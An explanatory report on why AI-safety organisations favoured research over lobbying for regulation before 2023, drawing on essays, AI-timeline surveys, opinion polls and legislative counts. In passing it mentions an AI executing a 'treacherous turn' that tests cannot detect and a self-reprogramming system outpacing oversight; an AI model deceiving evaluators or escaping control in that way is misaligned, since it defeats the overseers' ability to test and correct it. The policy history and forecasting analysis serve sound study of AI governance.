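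Dewey's point about levers comes closer to the opportunity explanation than anything else in these documents. But he blamed the commercial pressure to build AI. He did not claim that officials were refusing to listen, and he was unsure how they would behave. When someone asked about jobs, he wondered whether self-driving trucks might provoke a dramatic reaction from the American government, and said he would like to fund research on it. He wanted experts in place before any such reaction, so that nobody had to improvise a strategy "in a panic at the last minute".

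### Sudden breakthroughs and public inattention

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had a different reason to expect little from politics. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described the scenario that he and his colleagues tended to picture as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines some new insights with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and within weeks or hours the AI becomes vastly more capable. A regulator could do little about this, because the project would look unremarkable until almost the end. The best hope would be that the team already knew how to make its system safe.

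Yudkowsky took up the related problem of public attention in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky concluded that people who hesitate are mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

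He thought no event would do the same for human-level AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people could act without such a signal or wait until it was "too late to help much, in the best case". By action he meant technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. He borrowed a comparison from Russell: if astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once, even if they weren't sure how.

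The comparison works at least as well for policy. A government with thirty years' notice would want to start on treaties and emergency plans as well as science, because all of them take time. Two weeks before the essay appeared, Flynn had advised people interested in policy to build their careers until the direction became clear. His advice is easier to defend if people will be able to recognise when to start.

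The events of 2023 count heavily against the assumption that society would pay no attention until it was too late. Besides Biden's executive order and the British summit, there were congressional hearings and a statement in which prominent AI scientists warned of extinction. AI had caused little economic disruption by then, but governments reacted to language models that anyone could try and that had improved in public over several years. In the scenario of a secret project in a basement, they would have had no such warning.

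Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this did not make it common knowledge that human-level AI was near. Attention also doesn't guarantee good rules, since a government might rely on tests that could not detect a treacherous turn. But if society notices the risk without much help, a safety organisation can do more good by improving the rules than by persuading people that rules are needed.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky made nearly opposite predictions about public attention to AI, but both gave priority to research. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that if transformative AI were very close, many people would be intensely aware of its benefits and risks and would try to manage both. On that view, political effort could wait until attention came. Yudkowsky expected that attention would never come in time, so he had reason to think political effort was hopeless.

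### Which reasons depended on timelines

The table sets out how each reason would change if advanced AI seemed closer, or if governments became more willing to act.

| Reason not to seek regulation | Who gave it | Would a shorter timeline weaken it? | Would more willing governments weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI posed few risks | Karnofsky | Yes, because dangerous systems would be closer | No |
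| Nobody knew which law to ask for | Flynn; Bostrom and colleagues | Only indirectly, by making delay more costly | No |
| Alarm could turn AI researchers hostile | Karnofsky | Only if the researchers also expected AI sooner | No |
| The field had too few people | Dewey; Flynn | No, because there would be less time to train them | No |
| There were no good levers for slowing AI | Dewey | No | Yes |
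| A breakthrough might come too suddenly for politics | Yudkowsky | No | Only if governments could see it coming |

Only the first reason depends directly on the timeline. The last concerns how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level, not when it gets there. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2090 and still think the final step beyond it would take a week.

Willing governments would have removed only the lack of policy levers, and even with those levers, Dewey doubted whether slowing AI was desirable. What these people wrote at the time therefore gives little support to the idea that they chose research because they had no opportunity to pursue regulation.

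Most of the other reasons come down to the organisations not being ready, because they lacked proposals, trained people and allies among researchers. Much of this belongs to what Kingdon calls the policy stream, and it could have improved between 2017 and 2023 even if timelines and governments had stayed the same. The turn of 2023 may have happened partly because the organisations by then had proposals and people who could present them.

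How ready a proposal needs to be depends partly on timelines, though. An organisation that would hold out for a good proposal if it expected to have decades may accept a rough one if it expects to have five years. Flynn foresaw something like this when he wrote that there might be "a very narrow window of time" in which a great many people had to mobilise at once, depending on how slowly the research went and how soon advanced AI came. On that view, a shorter timeline could have led people into politics before anyone had answered the questions that had kept them out of it.

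### The case for starting early

Some people who studied AI policy in 2016 thought the argument for waiting was wrong. Among them were Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. Their paper *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) replied to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had told the BBC in 2015, "I think it's much too early to think about regulation." It also quoted Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, who had called it "way too early for explicit AI policy". Hassabis had signed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons, also in 2015, so he presumably meant rules for AI in general.

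Brundage and Bryson found two arguments behind such remarks: that AI was still at an early stage, and that clumsy rules would hold back its benefits. They answered the first by pointing out that people already used AI widely in search engines, satellite navigation and speech recognition. They answered the second by saying that policy includes much more than restriction. A government can also fund research or set standards that help companies work together, and such decisions may matter most while a technology is young.

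They added that governments already had AI policies, even if nobody called them that, so the only choice was how well to govern AI. Some rules applied directly to AI products, such as state laws on testing driverless cars. Others, such as patent law and tax credits for research, affected AI without mentioning it. Schools and city planners were also making plans for the next 15 to 20 years that AI might upset.

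Brundage and Bryson's main proposal was a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, an extension of Calo's idea for a robotics commission. It would bring together expertise that was thin and scattered across many agencies. The Department of Transportation, for example, had needed NASA's help to investigate Toyota's control systems when drivers reported that their cars were accelerating by themselves. Brundage and Bryson wanted special hiring rules so that the government could compete with industry salaries. They also wanted the government to fund research on safety and ethics inside technical projects, because the Human Genome Project's separate ethics programme had, by most accounts, changed neither policy nor the science. The commission or an existing office would also study possible futures for AI, including one in which machines competed broadly with human intelligence.

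Their first answer does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument, since he agreed that AI was already useful and widespread but thought it posed few risks. The second is more of a problem for him, because regulation might slow useful systems or drive research abroad, but a body of government experts need not do either. Its staff could also have helped to work out which law to pass when nobody knew.

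Brundage and Bryson also cited proposals by two legal scholars, Matthew Scherer and Andrew Tutt. Tutt wanted something like a Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. So concrete ideas existed by 2016, but FHI had no proposal that it trusted to make transformative AI safer. Karnofsky could have objected that an expert commission might later gain powers to restrict AI and use them badly. That is possible, but he also wanted better analysis of when to regulate, and a commission could have provided some.

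The disagreement was smaller in practice than it appeared. By June 2017 Brundage had written 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for people who wanted to enter the field. Wiblin (2017) introduced him in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* with questions such as who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent a military race. Brundage also commented on a draft of Flynn's post.

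### The policy institutions of 2017–2019

Dafoe finished the first draft of a research agenda for FHI in July 2017, the month Musk spoke to the governors, and published a full version in August 2018. "Leaders of governments and firms are asking for policy guidance," Dafoe (2018) wrote in *AI Governance*, and complained that scholars were paying almost no attention to the subject. He concluded that the world urgently needed research. If officials' interest were enough to produce a policy turn, we would expect proposals at this point instead.

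To explain the urgency, he asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory realises that one big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe wanted someone to be able to advise the laboratory and the governments concerned. He listed four possible catastrophes:

- dictators could use AI surveillance to make their rule permanent;
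- great powers could stumble into a nuclear war, or start one to stop a rival from getting ahead;
- highly capable systems could pursue goals that conflict with human values;
- competition could force everyone to give up what they value, little by little, to keep pace with their rivals.

Dafoe's agenda divided the research into the technical possibilities, the institutions an ideal world would have, and the politics between governments, companies and the public. Regulation shared one subsection with public opinion. Dafoe wrote the agenda to recruit and orient researchers, so it is field-building by this report's definition, even though its subject was government.

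Jason Matheny came closer to government action. He had worked at FHI, and from 2015 to 2018 he directed IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for American intelligence services. He also helped to lead work on the 2016 federal AI research plan, which included a short passage on long-term safety. Someone from the safety organisations' own circle therefore influenced a government document in 2015–2017, but he did so as an official already inside government, and he used his influence to support research.

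In 2019 Matheny became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that writes for policymakers. Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Flynn, who had advised waiting, also moved there. Brookings' profile *Carrick Flynn* describes him as the founding assistant director of FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI and later a research fellow at CSET.

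CSET and FHI's governance centre are better understood as preparation for a policy turn than as the turn itself. Open Philanthropy was now paying for CSET's staff in Washington, who wrote for officials, but CSET was founded to supply analysis and did not campaign for a law on advanced AI. It closely resembles the kind of institution Karnofsky had wanted in 2016, one with policy expertise and a reputation for careful work. Flynn had likewise advised people in 2017 to find influential positions, especially in the federal government, and be ready to mobilise.

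The timing also makes it unlikely that a new chance to pass laws on AI risk prompted this work. The White House consultation of 2016 was long over, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject. Security officials did care about competition with China in AI, which probably helped a think tank on emerging technology find readers. But the plan to train policy experts first and use them later dates from 2016 and 2017, when the planners expected to need those experts within about 20 years, possibly at short notice.

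## Forecasts of advanced AI in 2015–2017 and in 2023

In 2016, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the summer of 2022 that date had moved only to 2060, but by October 2023 it was 2047. At Open Philanthropy, the safety organisations' largest funder, forecast dates had already moved closer before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

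The timeline explanation is about what the safety organisations believed, so Open Philanthropy's change is more relevant than the researchers' change. It is also harder to document, because nobody seems to have asked the safety organisations the same question in both periods, whereas AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same question four times.

### The survey that produced 2040

The forecast that White House officials cited in 2016 was already more than three years old. It came from a short questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013. As they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they asked the experts to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in their looser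 sense of a machine that can do most jobs. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

That figure depends heavily on one group. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members want to build machines with general abilities. Their median was 2040. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek association for AI. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI also had a median of 2050, which was therefore the better figure to quote for the view of leading technical researchers.

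AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of surveys going back to 1972, mistakenly gives 2040 as the median for the most cited authors, when it is the median for all four groups combined.

Response rates also differed widely. Müller and Bostrom drew two of the groups from conferences they had organised or hosted, and 65% and 49% of those groups replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. AI Impacts pointed out that people who work on general AI probably know the most about it but are also likely to be too optimistic, because those who think it is achievable are more likely to join the field and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

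Müller and Bostrom's result was 27 years ahead. They knew that AI forecasts have a poor record and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made.

### How the wording changed the answers in 2016

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2016 with Allan Dafoe and two other colleagues. They wrote to everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main conferences on machine learning, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

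Grace and her colleagues used the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task instead of most jobs. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2061. A date calculated this way can differ from the middle respondent's answer, though people often call 2061 the median forecast.

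Grace and her colleagues also tested whether the wording of the question mattered. They asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent in the first half gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent in the second half gave it only a 30% chance. If the two halves had understood the questions in the same way, the second figure should have been close to 50%.

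A third wording changed the answers much more. Some respondents first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then said when machines could do every occupation. They gave this "full automation of labor" a 50% chance of arriving within 90 years. Yet a machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. The median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

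In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of HLMI over the same period, at least when the question was about tasks. Transformative AI is probably easier to achieve than HLMI, and Karnofsky gave only a minimum, so the two estimates don't show that they agreed. But they make it hard to argue that the safety organisations' main funder expected advanced AI much sooner than the field did.

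The median forecast was 2040 in 2013 and the combined forecast was 2061 in 2016, but this does not show that researchers became more pessimistic about progress. AI Impacts suspected that the stricter definition explained part of the difference. The two surveys also sampled different people, and forecasts varied greatly by where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74.

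FLI also polled researchers at its own conferences. The figures usually quoted from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) are median forecasts of 2055 at Puerto Rico in January 2015 and 2047 at Asilomar two years later. AlphaGo's victory between the two conferences may have changed some minds. But FLI chose whom to invite, and the guest lists differed, so the eight-year drop may only reflect the change in attendees.

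### The jump between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and 738 researchers replied. The forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060 (first reported as 2059, before AI Impacts improved its data cleaning). The wait had shortened from 45 years to 38, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only one year earlier. GPT-3, the language model on which ChatGPT was later built, had come out in 2020 and evidently had little effect on the average forecast.

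*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. The researchers contacted authors from six leading conferences and journals instead of two, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Taken together, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey.

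This change is unlikely to be due to sampling, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among researchers from the original two conferences and everyone else. The question's wording did affect the forecasts. Respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. But even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

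The forecast date for full automation of labor moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. On this question, researchers became less optimistic about the speed of progress between 2016 and 2022. The claim that their timelines hardly changed over that period therefore holds only for HLMI, though timelines did not shorten by much on either question.

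Grace and colleagues could not explain why forecasts for tasks and for occupations were about 70 years apart. Respondents may have thought of an occupation as including physical work, or pictured companies replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. Thinking through specific jobs first may also have made full automation seem harder.

Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average between 2022 and 2023. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates than in that year. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so a one-year shift is not trivial, but it is proportionally much smaller than the HLMI forecast's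 shift of 13 years out of 38. One possible reason is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' views about how far a single system could generalise more than their views about particular skills. Another is that the public mood affected their answers about the distant future, where they had less evidence.

The second possibility matters because the survey took place in October 2023, when the public campaign over AI risk had been running for months. The researchers' new forecast may partly reflect that campaign, and it can't have caused the safety organisations to start it. The summer 2022 survey is better evidence of what researchers believed before the campaign, and their forecast then was still 2060.

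AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for an even chance of HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for full automation moved earlier to 2098. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Forecasts kept getting earlier after 2023, so that year's shift was probably not just a brief reaction to ChatGPT.

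### What the safety organisations expected

Open Philanthropy's staff estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 several times, which allows a fairer comparison than a list of medians. Karnofsky gave an estimate in 2016, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance at about 15% in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In 2021 Karnofsky again wrote "more than 10%", and he did not expect the chance to reach 50% until around 2060, the same year as in the researchers' survey.

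Cotra's report estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and biological evolution as rough guides, and then projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022, her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the median to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35%. Had she learnt nothing new, that probability should have fallen slightly, because two of the sixteen years had passed without transformative AI.

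Cotra's forecast changed partly because it now concerned a less capable system, one that could greatly speed up AI research, for instance by taking over much of the programming. Such a system might arrive before one that could do everything else. Two people who agreed about the technology could give dates several years apart because they had different systems in mind. But an organisation's plans depend on when the danger begins, so a researcher who decides that a less capable system would be dangerous has the same reason to hurry as one who expects faster progress.

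Cotra's update was also explicitly personal. But she had written Open Philanthropy's most detailed forecast, so her change of mind is the best available sign that, before ChatGPT, people there were coming to expect advanced AI sooner. This shift seems to have come late, since estimates of the chance of advanced AI by 2036 stayed between 10% and 15%, or a little above, from 2016 to 2021.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one, shows a similar pattern. One of its questions is when someone will announce a general AI system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with human judges and the assembly of a model car. Max Roser of Our World in Data reported that the median forecast was 2040 in November 2022, and that it had come forward by about a decade that spring after several AI systems did better than people expected. During 2023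 it came forward again, to the early 2030s. Metaculus isn't a safety organisation, though many people who worried about AI followed the site and some submitted forecasts.

MIRI polled its staff in 2023, and their median forecast was nine years, less than half the 24 years in that year's survey of researchers. But a single poll cannot show a trend, and MIRI's staff may have had short timelines for a long time. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gave no date to compare with the poll.

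The table lists all these forecasts in order. "Years away" runs from the date of the forecast to the date for an even chance.

| Forecast | When | What would arrive | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 2012–13 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 2013 | The same | 2050 | 37 |
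| FLI poll, Puerto Rico | January 2015 | Human-level AI | 2055 | 40 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | HLMI, strict definition | 2061 | 45 |
| Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | May 2016 | Transformative AI | Not given; at least 10% by 2036 | – |
| FLI poll, Asilomar | January 2017 | Human-level AI | 2047 | 30 |
| Cotra, Open Philanthropy | September 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | 2021 | Transformative AI | About 2060 | 39 |
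| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | HLMI, strict definition | 2060 | 38 |
| Cotra, Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 | 18 |
| Metaculus | November 2022 | A system that passes a fixed set of tests | 2040 | 18 |
| Metaculus | 2023 | The same | Early 2030s | About 8–10 |
| MIRI staff poll | 2023 | Advanced AI | About 2032 | 9 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI, strict definition | 2047 | 24 |
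| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI, strict definition | 2042 | 18 |

Cotra's forecast and the researchers' forecast from the summer of 2022 are 20 years apart. The true disagreement was probably smaller, because HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task and transformative AI does not. But Cotra's estimate moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, while the researchers' estimate moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. Neither definition changed enough to fully explain that difference.

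### What the forecasts cannot settle

As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The accuracy of forecasts matters less for a history of motives than for a government's plans, because people act on their beliefs whether or not the beliefs are right.

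The effects of wording are a bigger problem. If researchers answer 17 or 34 years depending on the question's wording, many of them may have had no settled view before the survey. A guess made on the spot is unlikely to have shaped any earlier decision. Cotra's forecast is better evidence in this respect, since she spent over a year on it and published it for her colleagues to use.

The surveys also missed some of the people best placed to forecast advanced AI. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thought its latest sample had too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. A survey of conference authors would have reached more of them in 2016. If these researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, the later surveys may understate how much opinion in the field has changed.

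A cautious organisation could also have found a reason for urgency in the early part of the forecast range, even without any change in the midpoint. In the summer 2022 survey, the combined forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, only seven years away, while the midpoint was still 38 years away. In the 2023 survey, it reached 10% by 2027. These averages can hide a split, because they would also reach 10% early if a tenth of the researchers were nearly certain that HLMI was close and the rest thought it impossible for decades.

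Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner without becoming noticeably more pessimistic about its effects. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. On a similar question, Portfolio gives a median of 5% for 2023 and 10% for 2024.

The surveys' questions about safety research come closest to testing whether shorter timelines change what people want. In 2016, nearly half of respondents thought society should give this research a higher priority. In 2023 the figure was 70%, which Grace and colleagues found was only slightly higher than in 2022. Most of the increase therefore came between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast for HLMI barely moved, and very little came in the following year, when the forecast moved thirteen years earlier. Shorter timelines did not produce agreement about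 slowing down either. In December 2024, when the even-chance date was down to 2042, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower progress.

These respondents were mostly AI researchers who weren't campaigning, and ticking a box in favour of more safety research takes no effort. A safety organisation that took its own forecasts seriously might have reacted much more strongly. But among the people whose opinions AI Impacts measured most carefully, beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and beliefs about what to do changed at different times.

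## How much attention, money and staff each period had

Legislators around the world mentioned AI almost ten times as often in 2023 as in 2016. Over roughly the same years, the share of Americans who worried that AI might threaten the existence of the human race rose only from 44% to 55%. The mentions cover AI of every kind, from job training to weapons, while the poll was specifically about the danger that concerned the safety organisations.

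Like the count of mentions, most measures of attention show only that people were talking about AI, which is weak evidence that anyone would have listened to a proposal about catastrophic risk.

### What Americans told pollsters

The best like-for-like comparison comes from Monmouth University, whose pollsters asked the same questions by telephone in both periods. They interviewed 1,005 adults in the spring of 2015, about three months after FLI's Puerto Rico conference (Monmouth University, *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015), and 805 in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT (Monmouth University, 2023).

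| Answer | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard the term "artificial intelligence" | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried about it | 28% | 30% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |

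The increase in existential worry is probably real, because it is 11 percentage points and the combined sampling error of the two polls is about 6.5. It also came before the campaign of 2023, since FLI did not publish its pause letter until March. The public was therefore already worried when the safety organisations began to campaign that year. But the polls were nearly eight years apart, so the increase may have come well before ChatGPT.

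In 2015, more than two in five Americans said they worried about AI risk, so it is hard to claim that only an elite cared about it. Monmouth University found that worry was most common among people with no education beyond high school, at 54%, compared with 28% among college graduates. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard nothing. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings therefore probably explain little of the public's concern.

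That concern was also shallow. Nearly a third of respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and the pollsters had to explain it before asking whether it might end the human race. Telling an interviewer you are somewhat worried takes little effort, and politicians respond more to what voters raise themselves. Americans have long had a low opinion of AI without asking for laws about it. In 1987, 39% already expected it to do more harm than good.

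In 2023 Monmouth University's pollsters added a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They found 55% in favour and 41% against, with support from 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. They had not asked the question in 2015, so we can't tell whether support had grown. The agency Musk requested from the governors in 2017 might have been just as popular.

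Polls from 2023 produced higher numbers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% said AI poses a risk to humanity (Washington Examiner, *Majority sees artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, new poll shows*). YouGov surveyed voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten human existence and 72% preferred to slow its development (The Hill, *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*).

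The figures of 55%, 61% and 76% don't establish a rising trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. Monmouth asked how worried people were, while YouGov asked whether a threat was possible, and someone can think a disaster possible without worrying about it. Polling method also affected the answers on regulation. YouGov found 56% in favour of a federal agency, almost the same as Monmouth, but only 14% against, because 30% said they were unsure. Monmouth recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and 4% did.

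### News coverage and searches

From January 2017 to mid-2019, online news articles about AI mentioned jobs far more often than killer robots or autonomous weapons. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University, used data from GDELT, a project that monitors online news in 65 languages. It covered articles containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Words such as "job" and "unemployment" appeared in 17.7% of these articles, words about bias in 2.4%, and "killer robot" or "autonomous weapon" in 0.99%.

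These percentages are rough because they come from keyword searches. An article that praises a program for doing a good job would count as coverage of employment. An article about Bostrom's argument would count as coverage of killer robots only if it used those words, and the compilers did not search for "extinction" or "superintelligence". Still, a ratio of 18 to 1 is large. The count covers only 2017 to 2019, so it misses 2015 and 2016 and can't be compared with 2023.

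Google searches were another sign of limited public interest. Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on a chart, which it sets to 100, so its figures show rises and falls but not the number of searches. The AI Index found that American searches for "artificial intelligence" had been falling slowly since early 2018. By 2019 people searched just as often for TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI systems. Few people except programmers and students have a reason to look up TensorFlow, so the general public can't have been searching for AI very much. This series also stops in 2019, and it covers AI in general rather than AI risk.

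### Mentions of AI in legislatures

Counts of mentions in legislatures span more years, and they cover both periods. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* reports 1,247 mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The 2023 total was almost ten times the 2016 total, which implies about 220 mentions in 2016.

The totals depend heavily on the counting method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted each legislative session only once, however often AI came up in it, and used a slightly different list of countries. It described the resulting differences as minor, but the total for 2023 dropped by 28%, to 1,557. Britain's total dropped from 1,490 to 710, even though the new figure included an extra year. The growth rate is more reliable than the totals, since 2023 still had seven to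 eight times as many mentions as 2016 under the new method.

Much of this growth came before ChatGPT could have affected it. According to the 2024 edition, mentions rose nearly sixfold between 2016 and 2022, then by another 74% in 2023.

The early growth was even faster in the US Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* lists 17 mentions of AI in the Congress of 2015–16, 149 in 2017–18 and 506 in 2019–20. The counts come from Bloomberg Government data and cover bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports.

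This thirtyfold increase is some evidence against the opportunity explanation. If legislators' interest in AI were enough to draw the safety organisations into politics, a broad policy turn should have followed by 2020. Open Philanthropy funded a Washington think tank in 2019, but nobody in its circle campaigned for a law on advanced AI.

A defender of the explanation could reply that Congress was interested in AI issues other than catastrophe, and the laws it passed support this. In 2020 it told the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). Other laws mentioned AI only in passing, such as a spending act that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in it. These legislators would not necessarily have been receptive to someone who wanted to talk about superintelligence. But if the reply is right, mentions of AI in 2023 should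 be read with the same caution, since most of them were probably not about catastrophe either.

### Bills, laws and regulations

American lawmaking on AI grew from almost nothing, so the ratios are enormous.

| Measure | Early figure | 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures, 80 countries | About 220 (2016) | 2,175 | Almost 10 |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 1 (2015) | 181 | 181 |
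| US federal regulations that mention AI | 1 (2016) | 25 | 25 |
| AI laws passed by US states | 1 (2016) | 49 | 49 |

The ratio for bills is the least reliable. The 2015 figure comes from the 2022 edition of the index and the 2023 figure from the 2024 edition, and the 2025 edition lowered the 2023 figure to 171. The ratio also starts from a single bill in 2015, so it would halve if researchers found one more from that year.

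Legislators talked about AI much more in 2023, but they did not pass more laws about it. Congress passed 1 of the 181 AI bills proposed that year, compared with 3 of 130 in 2021. Across 128 countries, Stanford HAI counted 28 new laws that mentioned AI in 2023, down from 39 in 2022, and only two of the 28 were mainly about AI.

The count of regulations is also a poor measure of attention to advanced AI. Researchers searched the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 25 rules from 2023, but judged only 4 to be mainly about AI. One of those 4 explained how to register copyright in works that contain AI-generated material.

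### The FUTURE of AI Act and the government acts of 2023

In December 2017, Senator Cantwell and colleagues from both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. It would only have required the Department of Commerce to set up a committee of experts to advise on subjects such as jobs, bias, privacy and competition with other countries. The bill also defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person. It died without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2019. Congress created a similar committee two years later, as part of a large defence act.

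The National AI Commission Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2023, was much like the 2017 bill. Both would have begun by asking experts for advice, and neither passed. The 2023 bill was more ambitious, because its commission would have started from the assumption that regulation was coming and designed a comprehensive framework for it.

Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also held nine closed forums on AI. More than sixty senators attended the first, where they heard from Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg and Gates, and a later forum was partly about "doomsday scenarios". The Senate held no equivalent meetings in 2017, and only two governors asked Musk about AI at the governors' meeting that year. The forums produced no law on advanced AI.

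The most important actions came from presidents and ministers, who did not need a legislature's approval. Stanford HAI lists several from the second half of 2023:

- In July, the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to test their systems for safety before release and to share what they learnt about risks.
- On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
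- On 1 November, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration.
- On 2 November, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced systems.

Only the executive order placed new legal duties on developers. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. Altman had suggested something similar in 2015. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, so he did not have to ask Congress. That also made the order easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

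The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not. It was not binding, and some experts wanted it to go further. The British government had never set up the purely advisory commission that MPs requested in 2016, but it had now created a public body with its own staff to examine advanced AI.

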